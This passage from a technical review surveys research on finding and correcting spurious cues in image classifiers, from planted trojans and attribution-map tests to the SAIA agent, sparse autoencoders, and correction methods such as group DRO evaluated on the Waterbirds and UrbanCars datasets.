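The first step is to change the training images so that the cue predicts one label. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of children's hands, which a network had to sort by bone age. They pasted a hospital tag on the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

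The second step is to confirm that the trained network depends on the cue. If c is the cue, j the label linked to it and f(x) the network's answer for an image x without the cue, the test estimates

P( f(x with c added) = j | f(x) ≠ j ),

the chance that adding the cue changes some other answer to j. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as reliant on the cue if this figure was above 0.85, and as clean if it was below 0.1 for every label and all three cues. A good tool should raise an alarm for the reliant networks and not for the clean ones.

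### Sixteen attribution methods and an edge detector

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve cues, which security researchers call trojans, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network output "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as an elephant-skin texture that made it output "ice cream". The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, and the group relabelled photographs that happened to contain one as "cicada".

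Half of the patches and styles were meant to affect images of only one class. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet as an orangutan. The patches and styles each fooled the network on at least 80 per cent of suitable images, and all but one of the object cues did so on at least 40 per cent. The network's overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given little sign of the planted cues.

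The group tested 16 attribution methods on 100 images that contained a patch and measured how closely each method's maps matched the patch's true position. It compared the results with those of a simple edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network. Fifteen methods failed to beat the edge detector consistently, including layer-wise relevance propagation, which had exposed the copyright notice. The exception was occlusion, which covers one area at a time and records how much the score changes. Even occlusion has trouble with very small cues, very large ones and cues that act together.

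This is a poor result, because the methods were given images that contained the cue, and a developer may not have such images. But the measure is strict because it compares each map with the patch pixel by pixel. A map that marked only the emoji's eyes and mouth would score badly, even though a person could recognise the emoji from it.

### Making images that reveal the cue

Methods that synthesise images need no example of the cue. They adjust an artificial picture until the network responds strongly to it, in the hope that the cue will appear. Casper and colleagues tested seven:

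- four versions of feature visualisation, which looks for a picture that strongly activates a chosen neuron;
- TABOR, which was designed to reconstruct planted triggers;
- adversarial patches, which are small patches optimised to change the network's answer when pasted on other pictures;
- robust feature-level adversaries, which are similar patches made by adjusting an image generator's internal numbers.

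They also added two methods of their own. One retrains the image generator to produce many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches 265,457 ordinary pictures for those that the network represents most similarly to synthetic patches.

For each of the nine methods, 100 people looked at ten pictures per cue and chose the cue from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. No method helped people choose correctly more than half the time overall. TABOR and two of the feature visualisations did worst. Both kinds of feature-level adversary, SNAFUE and one other feature visualisation did best. People who saw pictures from all nine methods together did better than those who saw pictures from only one. No method generally succeeded in revealing the style cues, which, like compression, affect the whole picture.

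The list of options also made the task easier than real debugging, where someone would have to recognise a distorted fork without knowing to look for one.

### When the user does not suspect the cue

Adebayo and colleagues examined how attribution maps change when the user has no images with the cue. They compared maps using structural similarity, where a score of 0.2 to 0.4 means a weak resemblance and 0.5 to 0.7 a moderate one. On hand X-rays with the tag, maps from networks that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 against the correct map, which highlights only the tag, across four attribution methods. On X-rays without the tag, the maps had no tag to highlight and showed no clear sign of a problem. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even on images that contained it.

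The maps also raised false alarms. When a clean network processed X-rays with the tag, its maps still resembled a map of the tag alone, with similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61. Guided backpropagation, the method that best located the tag in networks that relied on it, also produced the strongest false alarms.

The group then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants saw only its predictions. Others also saw maps from the attribution method SmoothGrad, or a ranking of the training images that had most influenced each prediction. Another group saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on concepts specified in advance. Half the conditions included a warning about possible cues. The table gives the median rating, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

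| Explanation | Clean network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranking of training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the reliant network. Without the warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV still lowered its median rating by a point, but only to 3, which is the middle of the scale and would hardly stop anyone from using the classifier.

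### Explanations of a mislabelled vehicle detector

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) planted label errors instead of a cue. They trained one network on 3,400 correctly labelled photographs to detect buses and trains, and a second on a set in which every photograph labelled as a bus or train showed a car, van or truck. People with machine learning experience studied 32 examples with both networks' predictions, then answered 15 questions, most of them about which network was more likely to classify a particular image correctly.

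Some participants also saw heatmaps, either with the examples only or with both the examples and the questions. The researchers designed an "oracle" heatmap, which revealed the right answer through a simple highlighting pattern, as an upper limit on what heatmaps could achieve.

| Explanation | Correct answers, heatmaps with examples only (%) | Correct answers, heatmaps with examples and questions (%) |
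|---|---:|---:|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0 | 48.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| Oracle | 72.2 | 75.6 |

Participants answered 67.8 per cent of the questions correctly without heatmaps. Their scores with heatmaps did not differ significantly from this after a correction for multiple comparisons, although the drop to 48.9 per cent came close to significance. In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a network's answer. They were right 56.9 per cent of the time without heatmaps and 54.2 to 68.1 per cent with them, again without a significant difference.

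These results are weak evidence that heatmaps do not help. The reported percentages are consistent with only six people in each group, too few to distinguish even a 12-point gain from chance. Participants' descriptions of the networks are more revealing. Of those who saw the oracle, 41.7 per cent mentioned that one network mistook other vehicles for buses or trains, compared with 16.7 per cent of those without heatmaps and 12.5 per cent of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

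In the blurring task, 83.3 per cent of people without heatmaps noticed that blurring did not change the answer when the network had found no bus or train, but only 12.5 per cent of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM heatmaps did. People who had a heatmap for every picture tended to interpret each one separately, which may have distracted them from simple patterns in the predictions.

### Information in the maps that people miss

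In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues that explanations may contain evidence of a cue even if people cannot see it. They tested this by using a classifier instead of a person to look for that evidence. For each planted cue (a square, a stripe or random noise), they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean networks to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could tell reliant from clean networks using explanations from the remaining 60.

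On pictures of three-dimensional shapes, its accuracy with heatmaps was at least 98.7 per cent. It did almost as well on images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class linked to it, although the group could see nothing suspicious in those heatmaps. On flat shapes, its accuracy with heatmaps was 72 to 83 per cent.

Cardozo and colleagues also showed that structural similarity can be a misleading measure. In one test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for locating a known cue, close to the score of 1 for perfect heatmaps. Their classifier correctly found no information in the noise.

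However, the classifier had learned from dozens of networks that relied on the same cue, and a developer would have to know the cue to train such networks. The experiment shows that a cue leaves traces in a network's explanations, at least for simple shapes, but it does not provide a way to find an unsuspected cue in a single network.

### An agent that tests its own hypotheses

More recent tools automate the whole search. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, published in October 2025, describe an agent called SAIA. A language model that can process images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, controls it by writing short programs. To find what a network relies on when it recognises teddy bears, for instance, SAIA works as follows:

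1. It can retrieve the ImageNet pictures with the highest teddy-bear scores and look for what they have in common.
2. It lists hypotheses, such as a preference for teddy bears in classrooms.
3. It generates new pictures or edits existing ones to change one attribute at a time, and records the network's scores.
4. It revises the list and repeats the experiments until it reaches a conclusion.
5. A separate language model then writes descriptions for ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All of them include a teddy bear, but only the first ten have the supposed attribute.
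6. An image generator makes the pictures and the network scores them. If the two sets' average scores are too close, SAIA looks at which pictures broke the pattern and starts again.

In the published example, the classroom hypothesis failed this check. Pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so SAIA changed its hypothesis. SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds and never runs more than ten. Each round takes 10 to 20 minutes, and ten rounds cost about $3.

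Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with 18 kinds of planted reliance on an attribute. Each model combines an object detector with a second network that checks for the attribute, and lowers the detector's score if it is missing. The attribute can be a background, such as a beach behind a bird, an object's colour or material, or a person's age or gender. Some of the planted cues run against common associations. For example, one apron detector gives higher scores to aprons worn by men.

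The main measure was how well SAIA's description predicted high and low scores on newly generated pictures. SAIA's results on this measure improved over successive rounds and exceeded those of an otherwise similar agent that did not check its conclusions. SAIA also did better than the best of ten independent runs of that agent, so its advantage did not come simply from having more attempts. The measure favours SAIA somewhat, though, because SAIA uses nearly the same test to decide when to stop. In a more independent comparison, GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the truth. When the planted reliance was strong, it chose SAIA's description over those of the other methods 59 to 62 per cent of the time, modestly above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

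Ten other models each relied on two attributes. Five of them required both at once, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes in four of these. In the other five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one, probably because it stopped after finding the first. The agent without the check never found both. SAIA was also less accurate on preferences that run against common associations, perhaps because the language model is less likely to propose them. Newer language models and image generators may do better.

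### Discarding image tokens

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (April 2026), Kang, Anzaku and colleagues use the fact that vision transformers can process any number of tokens, the lists of numbers that represent patches of a picture. The transformer they tested turns each picture into 196 tokens, one per patch, and any of them can be left out. Occlusion, by contrast, has to cover the patch with something, such as a grey square, and the network may react to the square rather than to the missing content.

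The method removes one token at a time. If ŷ is the probability of the correct label for the whole picture and ŷ₋ₖ the probability without token k, the token's influence is

zₖ = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ.

The method then compares tokens inside and outside a box that someone has drawn around the object:

maximum index = (largest zₖ outside the box) / (largest zₖ inside the box)

If removing part of a watermark lowers the probability by 0.06 and removing any token on the carton lowers it by at most 0.02, the index is 3. An index above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box. A second index uses averages instead of maximums.

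Kang and colleagues applied this to three networks with the same architecture, using ImageNet's validation images but leaving out 11,221 in which the box covered nearly the whole image. On the 26,317 pictures that all three networks classified correctly, the maximum index averaged 0.64 for a network trained with labels. It averaged 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE, two networks that had first learned from pictures without labels. The training method therefore affects how much a network uses the surroundings. The classes space bar, puck and ping-pong ball had the highest values in all three networks. Some individual pictures with high values had watermarks.

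The maximum index tends to be higher for small objects because an object such as a ping-pong ball covers few tokens and leaves many outside the box, and the largest of many values tends to exceed the largest of a few. For the network trained with labels, the maximum index was 0.88 for objects covering up to 40 tokens and 0.51 for those covering more than 120, while the average index rose from 0.37 to 0.64. Small objects therefore appear to make the network rely more on the surroundings by the maximum index, but less by the average index. The network's reliance on the surroundings is probably real for space bars and pucks, since earlier tests that removed or obscured the object also singled them out.

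Removing one token at a time can miss evidence that is repeated across the picture. If any patch of grass is enough for the network to predict "cow", removing one patch doesn't change the prediction. The boxes are also a rough guide to which features are core. In one picture labelled "rapeseed", the box covers a few plants in a field full of them, so the rest of the field counts as surroundings.

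### Sparse autoencoders

An incidental cue may not correspond to any one place in a picture or to any one of the network's internal numbers. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, split these numbers, called activations, into features that a person can inspect and switch off. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that takes the activations x for one patch and computes a much longer list, f(x), in which most entries are zero. It then reconstructs the activations from that list:

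f(x) = ReLU(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁)

x̂ = W₂ f(x) + b₂

Training chooses the tables of weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

as small as possible. The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. With few features available for any one patch, each tends to stand for something recognisable. Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 features and interpreted each one by looking at the pictures that activated it most.

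Researchers tested what a feature does by changing its value, reconstructing the activations and passing them to the rest of the network. They also added back the original reconstruction error, x − x̂, so that the changed feature was the only difference. When they reduced a "blue feathers" feature in a picture of a blue jay, a classifier built on CLIP changed its answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. When they suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2, a system that labels each part of a picture changed the label "sand" to "earth, ground" or "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged.

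Blue feathers are a core feature of a blue jay, so this example does not reveal a shortcut. But a developer could test a suspected cue the same way, for instance by switching off a watermark feature and checking whether the probability of "carton" falls. SpuFix can make a similar correction to components of a class score, whereas an autoencoder works on earlier activations and does not depend on a list of classes. The evidence for autoencoders is mainly selected examples, and people still have to search for the relevant features by hand. Stevens and colleagues' examples do not show how often such a search would find a planted cue.

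### What each tool needs

| Tool | Images | Access to the network | A person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | Some that contain the cue | Internals for most methods; scores only for occlusion | Recognise the highlighted area as incidental |
| TCAV | Examples of the suspected cue | Internals | Guess the cue beforehand |
| Ranking of training images | The training set and a test image with the cue | Internals | Notice what the top images share |
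| Image synthesis | None with the cue; SNAFUE needs a large collection of pictures | Internals | Recognise the cue in the results |
| SAIA | A collection to search for high-scoring pictures; it makes the rest | Scores only | Name the object and judge the attribute found |
| Token discarding | Labelled images with boxes around the object | Scores from a vision transformer run without some tokens | Draw the boxes and interpret what lies outside |
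| Sparse autoencoder | Many, without labels | Internals that can be read and changed | Find and interpret the features |

TCAV is the only one of these tools that requires the user to guess the cue before the search begins. Attribution maps and rankings of training images are of little use on pictures without the cue, so choosing the pictures is in effect a guess. SAIA uses a language model to generate most of the guesses.

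### Whether planted cues are too easy to find

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planted cues may be much easier to find than natural ones, because planting tends to create a strong link between cue and label. Their patches worked on at least 80 per cent of images, and Adebayo and colleagues required more than 85 per cent. By contrast, the carton watermark raised a ResNet-50's average probability of "carton" by only 7.6 points. SAIA's benchmark may also be easy because researchers specified most of the planted attributes in words, so a language model can give the right answer in a sentence. A natural cue, such as a compression trace, may have no simple description.

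Even an easy test can expose a bad tool. If an attribution map cannot locate a bright patch that controls the prediction, there is little reason to trust it to find a faint watermark. Failures on planted cues are therefore more informative than successes. Casper and colleagues are cautious even about failures, because they tested only twelve cues, with one style of multiple-choice question.

Planted cues are also harder to guess in one respect, because they are arbitrary. Someone picturing photographs of hummingbirds may well think of feeders, but nobody would expect a fork to indicate a cicada. However, a person with access to the training images might not need to guess. Casper and colleagues added patches to one training image in 3,000. If that rate applies to each patch, about 430 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would show the smiley emoji with the label "bullfrog". Anyone looking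 through that class would notice them, because they would make up about a quarter of it.

Researchers can weaken planted cues to make them more like natural ones. When Li and colleagues did this, SAIA's descriptions became less accurate but still improved with each round of checking.

Some of these tools have also found cues that nobody planted. SNAFUE found that pasting a picture of a cat on a photograph of an envelope can make a network label the image "carton", perhaps because cats like to sit in boxes. SAIA reported that CLIP gives teachers higher scores in front of a classroom background, and that YOLOv8, a detector trained for driving scenes, gives pedestrians higher scores at crosswalks. The tools can therefore find natural cues, but without a complete list of such cues, nobody can count how many they missed. A lower score is also not necessarily an error, since YOLOv8 may still detect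 the pedestrian away from the crosswalk.

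## Waterbirds and UrbanCars as tests of correction methods

Correction methods train a classifier not to rely on a known cue. Researchers compare these methods on datasets in which they planted the cue themselves, so they know for every image whether the cue agrees with the label. Waterbirds, the most widely used of these datasets, has one planted cue. UrbanCars has two, and reducing a classifier's reliance on one often increases its reliance on the other.

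### Four groups of birds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds cut from photographs onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. A network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95 per cent of the birds of each type appear on the matching background.

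| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---:|---:|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 of the 4,795 images, or 95 per cent, but wrong on every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group g the classifier f does worst:

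min_g P( f(x) = y | g )

For the background rule this is zero.

In the test images, each type of bird appears equally often on land and water, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure accuracy on. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training images. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained in the usual way scored 97.3 per cent on average and 60.0 per cent in its worst group. Waterbirds on land count for 1.2 per cent of the average, so getting 40 per cent of them wrong would lower it by less than half a percentage point.

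The same network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it must have partly memorised them. When the researchers stopped training after one epoch (one pass through the images), it scored 93.8 per cent on average and 6.7 per cent in the worst group, close to the scores that the background rule would give.

### Balancing the groups

The most direct correction makes the background uninformative. Subsampling does this by keeping 56 random images from each of the four groups, so that half the birds on each background are waterbirds. This leaves 224 images and discards the other 95 per cent. Reweighting keeps every image but draws from each group equally often during training, so it draws each image of a waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy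 from 63.7 to 88.0 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 97.0 to 95.1 per cent.

Both methods need a cue label for every training image, here a record of whether the background is land or water. Without cue labels, a developer can only balance the classes. That would give equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, but 95 per cent of each would still be on the matching background.

### Minimising the largest group loss

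Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, also uses cue labels but changes the goal of training. Instead of the average loss over all images, it minimises the average loss of the group with the highest one:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here n_g is the number of training images in group g and ℓ is the loss on one image. The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g and repeats three steps:

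1. It takes training images from a group and computes their loss.
2. It multiplies that group's weight by exp(η ℓ), where η is a small constant, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to one.
3. It adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, by an amount proportional to q_g.

Groups with high losses gain weight, so they influence the network more.

With the usual training settings, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to only 76.9 per cent. It brought no gain on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which gender is a cue to blond hair. A large network can reach almost zero loss on every training image, which makes the largest group loss almost zero too, even if the network does poorly on new images.

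Group DRO therefore needs regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training images perfectly. When Sagawa and colleagues strengthened a penalty on large parameters, λ‖θ‖², by raising λ from 0.0001 to 1, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6 per cent with group DRO but fell to 21.3 per cent with ordinary training. If a network cannot fit every image, ordinary training sacrifices accuracy in the smallest group, where errors add least to the average loss.

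Accuracy on waterbirds on land still dropped by 15.4 points between training and test images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To allow for this, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size. With C = 2, the added term is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent. A wider search over settings raised worst-group accuracy to 91.4 per cent, only 3.4 points above reweighting.

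Correction can still work when the cue labels are somewhat inaccurate. In one CelebA experiment, researchers replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent with the correct labels and 37.8 per cent with ordinary training.

### Training a second network on the first one's mistakes

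Labelling the background of every image takes a lot of work. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid most of it by using a network's early reliance on the cue to find the images that contradict it. They train a first network for a few epochs and collect the set E of training images that it gets wrong. They then train a second network in which each of those images counts λ times:

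λ Σ_{i in E} ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Suppose the first network relies only on the background, so that E consists of the 240 birds on the wrong background. With λ = 19, the 56 waterbirds on land count as 1,064, about as many as the 1,057 on water, and the 184 landbirds on water count as 3,496, about as many as the 3,498 on land. The background then carries almost no information about the bird's class. In practice, E also contains images that are hard for other reasons, and it becomes empty if the first network trains too long.

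The length of the first training run and the value of λ therefore matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues choose both by worst-group accuracy on a small validation set, which does need cue labels. They report that the method closed 75 per cent of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and two text tasks.

### Retraining only the last layer

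A network that relies on the background may still have learned what the birds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds, then testing them on birds against plain grey backgrounds. When 95 per cent of the training backgrounds matched, worst-group accuracy was 73.8 per cent on ordinary test images and 93.7 per cent on grey. When all of them matched, the figures were 38.4 and 94 per cent. A network trained on evenly mixed backgrounds did only slightly better on grey, at 94.7 per cent.

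The networks could evidently recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on the classification. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class scores for a picture are roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Giving the background less weight in the last layer could therefore correct much of the error.

Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, does this after ordinary training. It freezes every layer except the last, so that each image x becomes a fixed list of features φ(x). It then fits new last-layer weights w to a small set B of images with equal numbers from each group:

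min_w Σ_{i in B} −log p(yᵢ | φ(xᵢ); w)

Only the images in B need cue labels. The network should not have trained on these images, because retraining the last layer on the original training images works much less well. Kirichenko and colleagues report that their method matches or exceeds the best earlier methods on the standard benchmarks, and that retraining the last layer of a large ImageNet model takes minutes.

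The features in the bird results could have come from Waterbirds or from pretraining on ImageNet, which has many bird classes. The group therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit above a harder picture. When the digit predicted the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was zero. A new last layer could still recover the lower picture well when that picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but less well when it was a car or truck. When the digit was wrong in 1 per cent of training images, recovery was almost complete for all three kinds of picture.

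### How far simple balancing goes

These results come from different papers, some of which tuned their networks more carefully than others. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, ran each combination five times, and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test images, and its last column also covers two text tasks.

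| Method | Cue labels on training images | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | Mean of four tasks (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6 | 75.6 | 74.1 |
| Reweighting classes | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 76.2 |
| Subsampling classes | No | 82.4 | 79.9 | 69.6 |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 78.8 |
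| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 80.5 |

On the two image tasks, the three methods that use cue labels did not differ significantly. Group DRO has the highest mean across tasks only because it led by 8.4 points on one text task. Subsampling did as well on Waterbirds with 224 images as other methods did with all 4,795, and it trained about seven times as fast as group DRO. Pretraining on ImageNet probably helped, since 224 images would hardly be enough to train a bird classifier from scratch.

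Ordinary training reached 85.5 per cent on Waterbirds here, compared with 60 to 64 per cent in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Much of the gain that earlier papers attributed to new methods may therefore have come from comparing them with a poorly tuned network. In this table, Just Train Twice closes 0.6 of the 7.0 points between ordinary training and group DRO, or 9 per cent, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 75 per cent.

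Every method in the table used cue labels on the validation images. When Idrissi and colleagues instead chose the settings by average accuracy, which needs no cue labels, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points. Group DRO's score dropped to about 66 per cent, below that of ordinary training with well-chosen settings. A developer who can label cues on only a few images should therefore start with the validation images.

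### UrbanCars: two cues at once

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to test what happens when a dataset has more than one cue. Each of its 8,000 training images shows a car in the centre, with another object pasted to its right. The network must distinguish "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" ones, such as trucks and vans. The two cues are the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and the pasted object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue independently matches the car's class in 95 per cent of images, so both match in 90.25 per cent and neither matches in 0.25 per cent, or 20 images.

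Worst-group accuracy usually reflects only the rare images in which both cues are misleading, so Li and colleagues also measured accuracy when only one cue was misleading. In the table, typical accuracy is an average over the test images, weighted so that the cues match the label as often as in training. The other columns give the change from that average, in percentage points, on images with a misleading background, a misleading object or both.

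| Method | Cues labelled in training | Typical accuracy (%) | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Subsampling groups | Background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling groups | Object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling groups | Both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
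| Group DRO | Background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 97.4 | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 89.7 | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| Just Train Twice, 1 epoch | None | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
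| Just Train Twice, 2 epochs | None | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Subsampling with only background labels eliminated the drop in accuracy from misleading backgrounds but more than tripled the drop from misleading objects. Balancing the backgrounds makes them useless as a cue, but the object still matches the car 95 per cent of the time, so relying on it becomes the easiest way to reduce the training loss. Li and colleagues call this a "Whac-A-Mole" problem, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

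Worst-group accuracy alone would not show much of the effect of subsampling by background. Subsampling raised accuracy from about 28 to 57 per cent on images where both cues mislead, but lowered it from about 86 to 56 per cent on images where only the object misleads. The latter are 19 times as common in the training data as the former.

Labelling both cues solves the problem, but balancing all eight groups then leaves only ten images in each, or 80 in total. This explains why subsampling reached only 71.1 per cent accuracy even on typical images. Each further two-valued cue doubles the number of groups, so the smallest groups quickly run out of images.

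Just Train Twice fails for a different reason, which is that one set of mistakes could not reveal both the background cue and the object cue. After one epoch, the first network's answers matched the background in 82.6 per cent of validation images and the object in 60.6 per cent. Its mistakes were therefore mostly images with a misleading background, and repeating them in the second network's training made that network rely less on the background but more on the object. When the first network trained for two epochs, its answers matched each cue about 71 per cent of the time, and the second network relied less on the object but more on the background.

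Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, needs to know what kinds of cue there are but not which images contain them. It makes altered copies of the training images, some with backgrounds swapped between classes and others with the objects swapped. One last layer learns from each kind of alteration and another from the unaltered images. A further classifier estimates the probability P(d | x) that image x has alteration d, and the final class scores s(x) are a weighted sum of the scores from the separate last layers:

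s(x) = Σ_d P(d | x) s_d(x)

The separate layers keep one alteration from interfering with another. Last Layer Ensemble lost only 5.9 points of accuracy when both cues were misleading. DI, which was trained with labels for both cues, lost none on these images, but its typical accuracy was 89.0 per cent, compared with 96.7 per cent for the ensemble. Last Layer Ensemble is still limited because someone has to know every cue in advance and be able to alter it.

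### Do networks abandon shortcuts by themselves?

If networks eventually gave up shortcuts during training, longer training might make these corrections unnecessary. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that this can happen through weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each step. They assume that a rule based on a cue needs larger parameters than one based on core features. Let V₁ and V₂ be the sums of the squared parameters for the two solutions, and γ the fraction by which each step shrinks that sum. The number of steps before the network abandons the cue is then proportional to

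(1/γ) log(V₁/V₂).

For example, if γ is 0.0001, a ratio of 37 gives about 36,000 steps and a ratio of 3 gives about 11,000. The theory predicts that the network keeps using the shortcut if weight decay is too weak, stops using it after a delay if weight decay is moderate, and fails to learn if weight decay is too strong.

The evidence for this is mixed. The researchers added coloured borders to CIFAR-10 images, with the colour matching the image's class 95 per cent of the time, and tested the networks on images without borders. Accuracy was 58 to 69 per cent with weak weight decay, 55 to 58 per cent with moderate and 26 to 44 per cent with strong. If moderate weight decay had made the networks abandon the border, it should have given the highest accuracy. The delay also did not vary with weight decay as predicted. On Waterbirds, the parameters shrank as expected, but the networks did not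 switch from using the background to using the bird.

The paper also contradicts itself on a central assumption, describing the shortcut solution as having larger parameters in one passage and smaller ones in another. Sagawa and colleagues' results make it even less likely that shrinking the parameters is enough. Under ordinary training, a strong penalty on large parameters lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent.

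Truong and Truong got a clearer result by varying how reliable the border was in training. As the share of borders with the correct colour rose from 50 to 80, 95 and 100 per cent, accuracy on images without borders fell from 78.2 to 74.8, 58.5 and 10.2 per cent. The last figure is what guessing would give, as expected for a cue that is never wrong in the training data.

### Guidance from language models

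Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, looked for a correction that needs no cue labels and no knowledge of the cue. They tried two ways of using a language model whose parameters stay fixed. Implicit guidance passes the image features through a block of the language model before they reach the classifier. Explicit guidance has the language model turn a description of each class into a list of numbers, then trains the image network so that similarities between images resemble those between the descriptions of their classes. For a batch of N images, it adds this term to the loss:

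(1/N²) ‖S_v − S_l‖²

S_v is the table of similarities between the images' features, and S_l the corresponding table for the descriptions.

| Group | Ordinary training (%) | Explicit guidance (%) | Implicit guidance (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbirds on land | 95.3 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 77.0 | 83.5 | 86.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8 | 47.6 | 46.1 |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5 | 18.2 | 20.2 |

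Both methods helped in every group, but the networks still misclassified four-fifths of the waterbirds on land. Ordinary training also did much worse here than in the earlier studies, so the networks are not directly comparable.

The explicit method probably gained little from the language model's information about birds. Waterbirds has only two classes, so S_l contains two values, one for pairs of the same class and one for pairs of different classes. The extra term mainly pushes images of the same class towards similar features, whatever their background. That could help by itself, and a method that pushed features together in this way without a language model would be a useful comparison.

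### From planted cues to natural photographs

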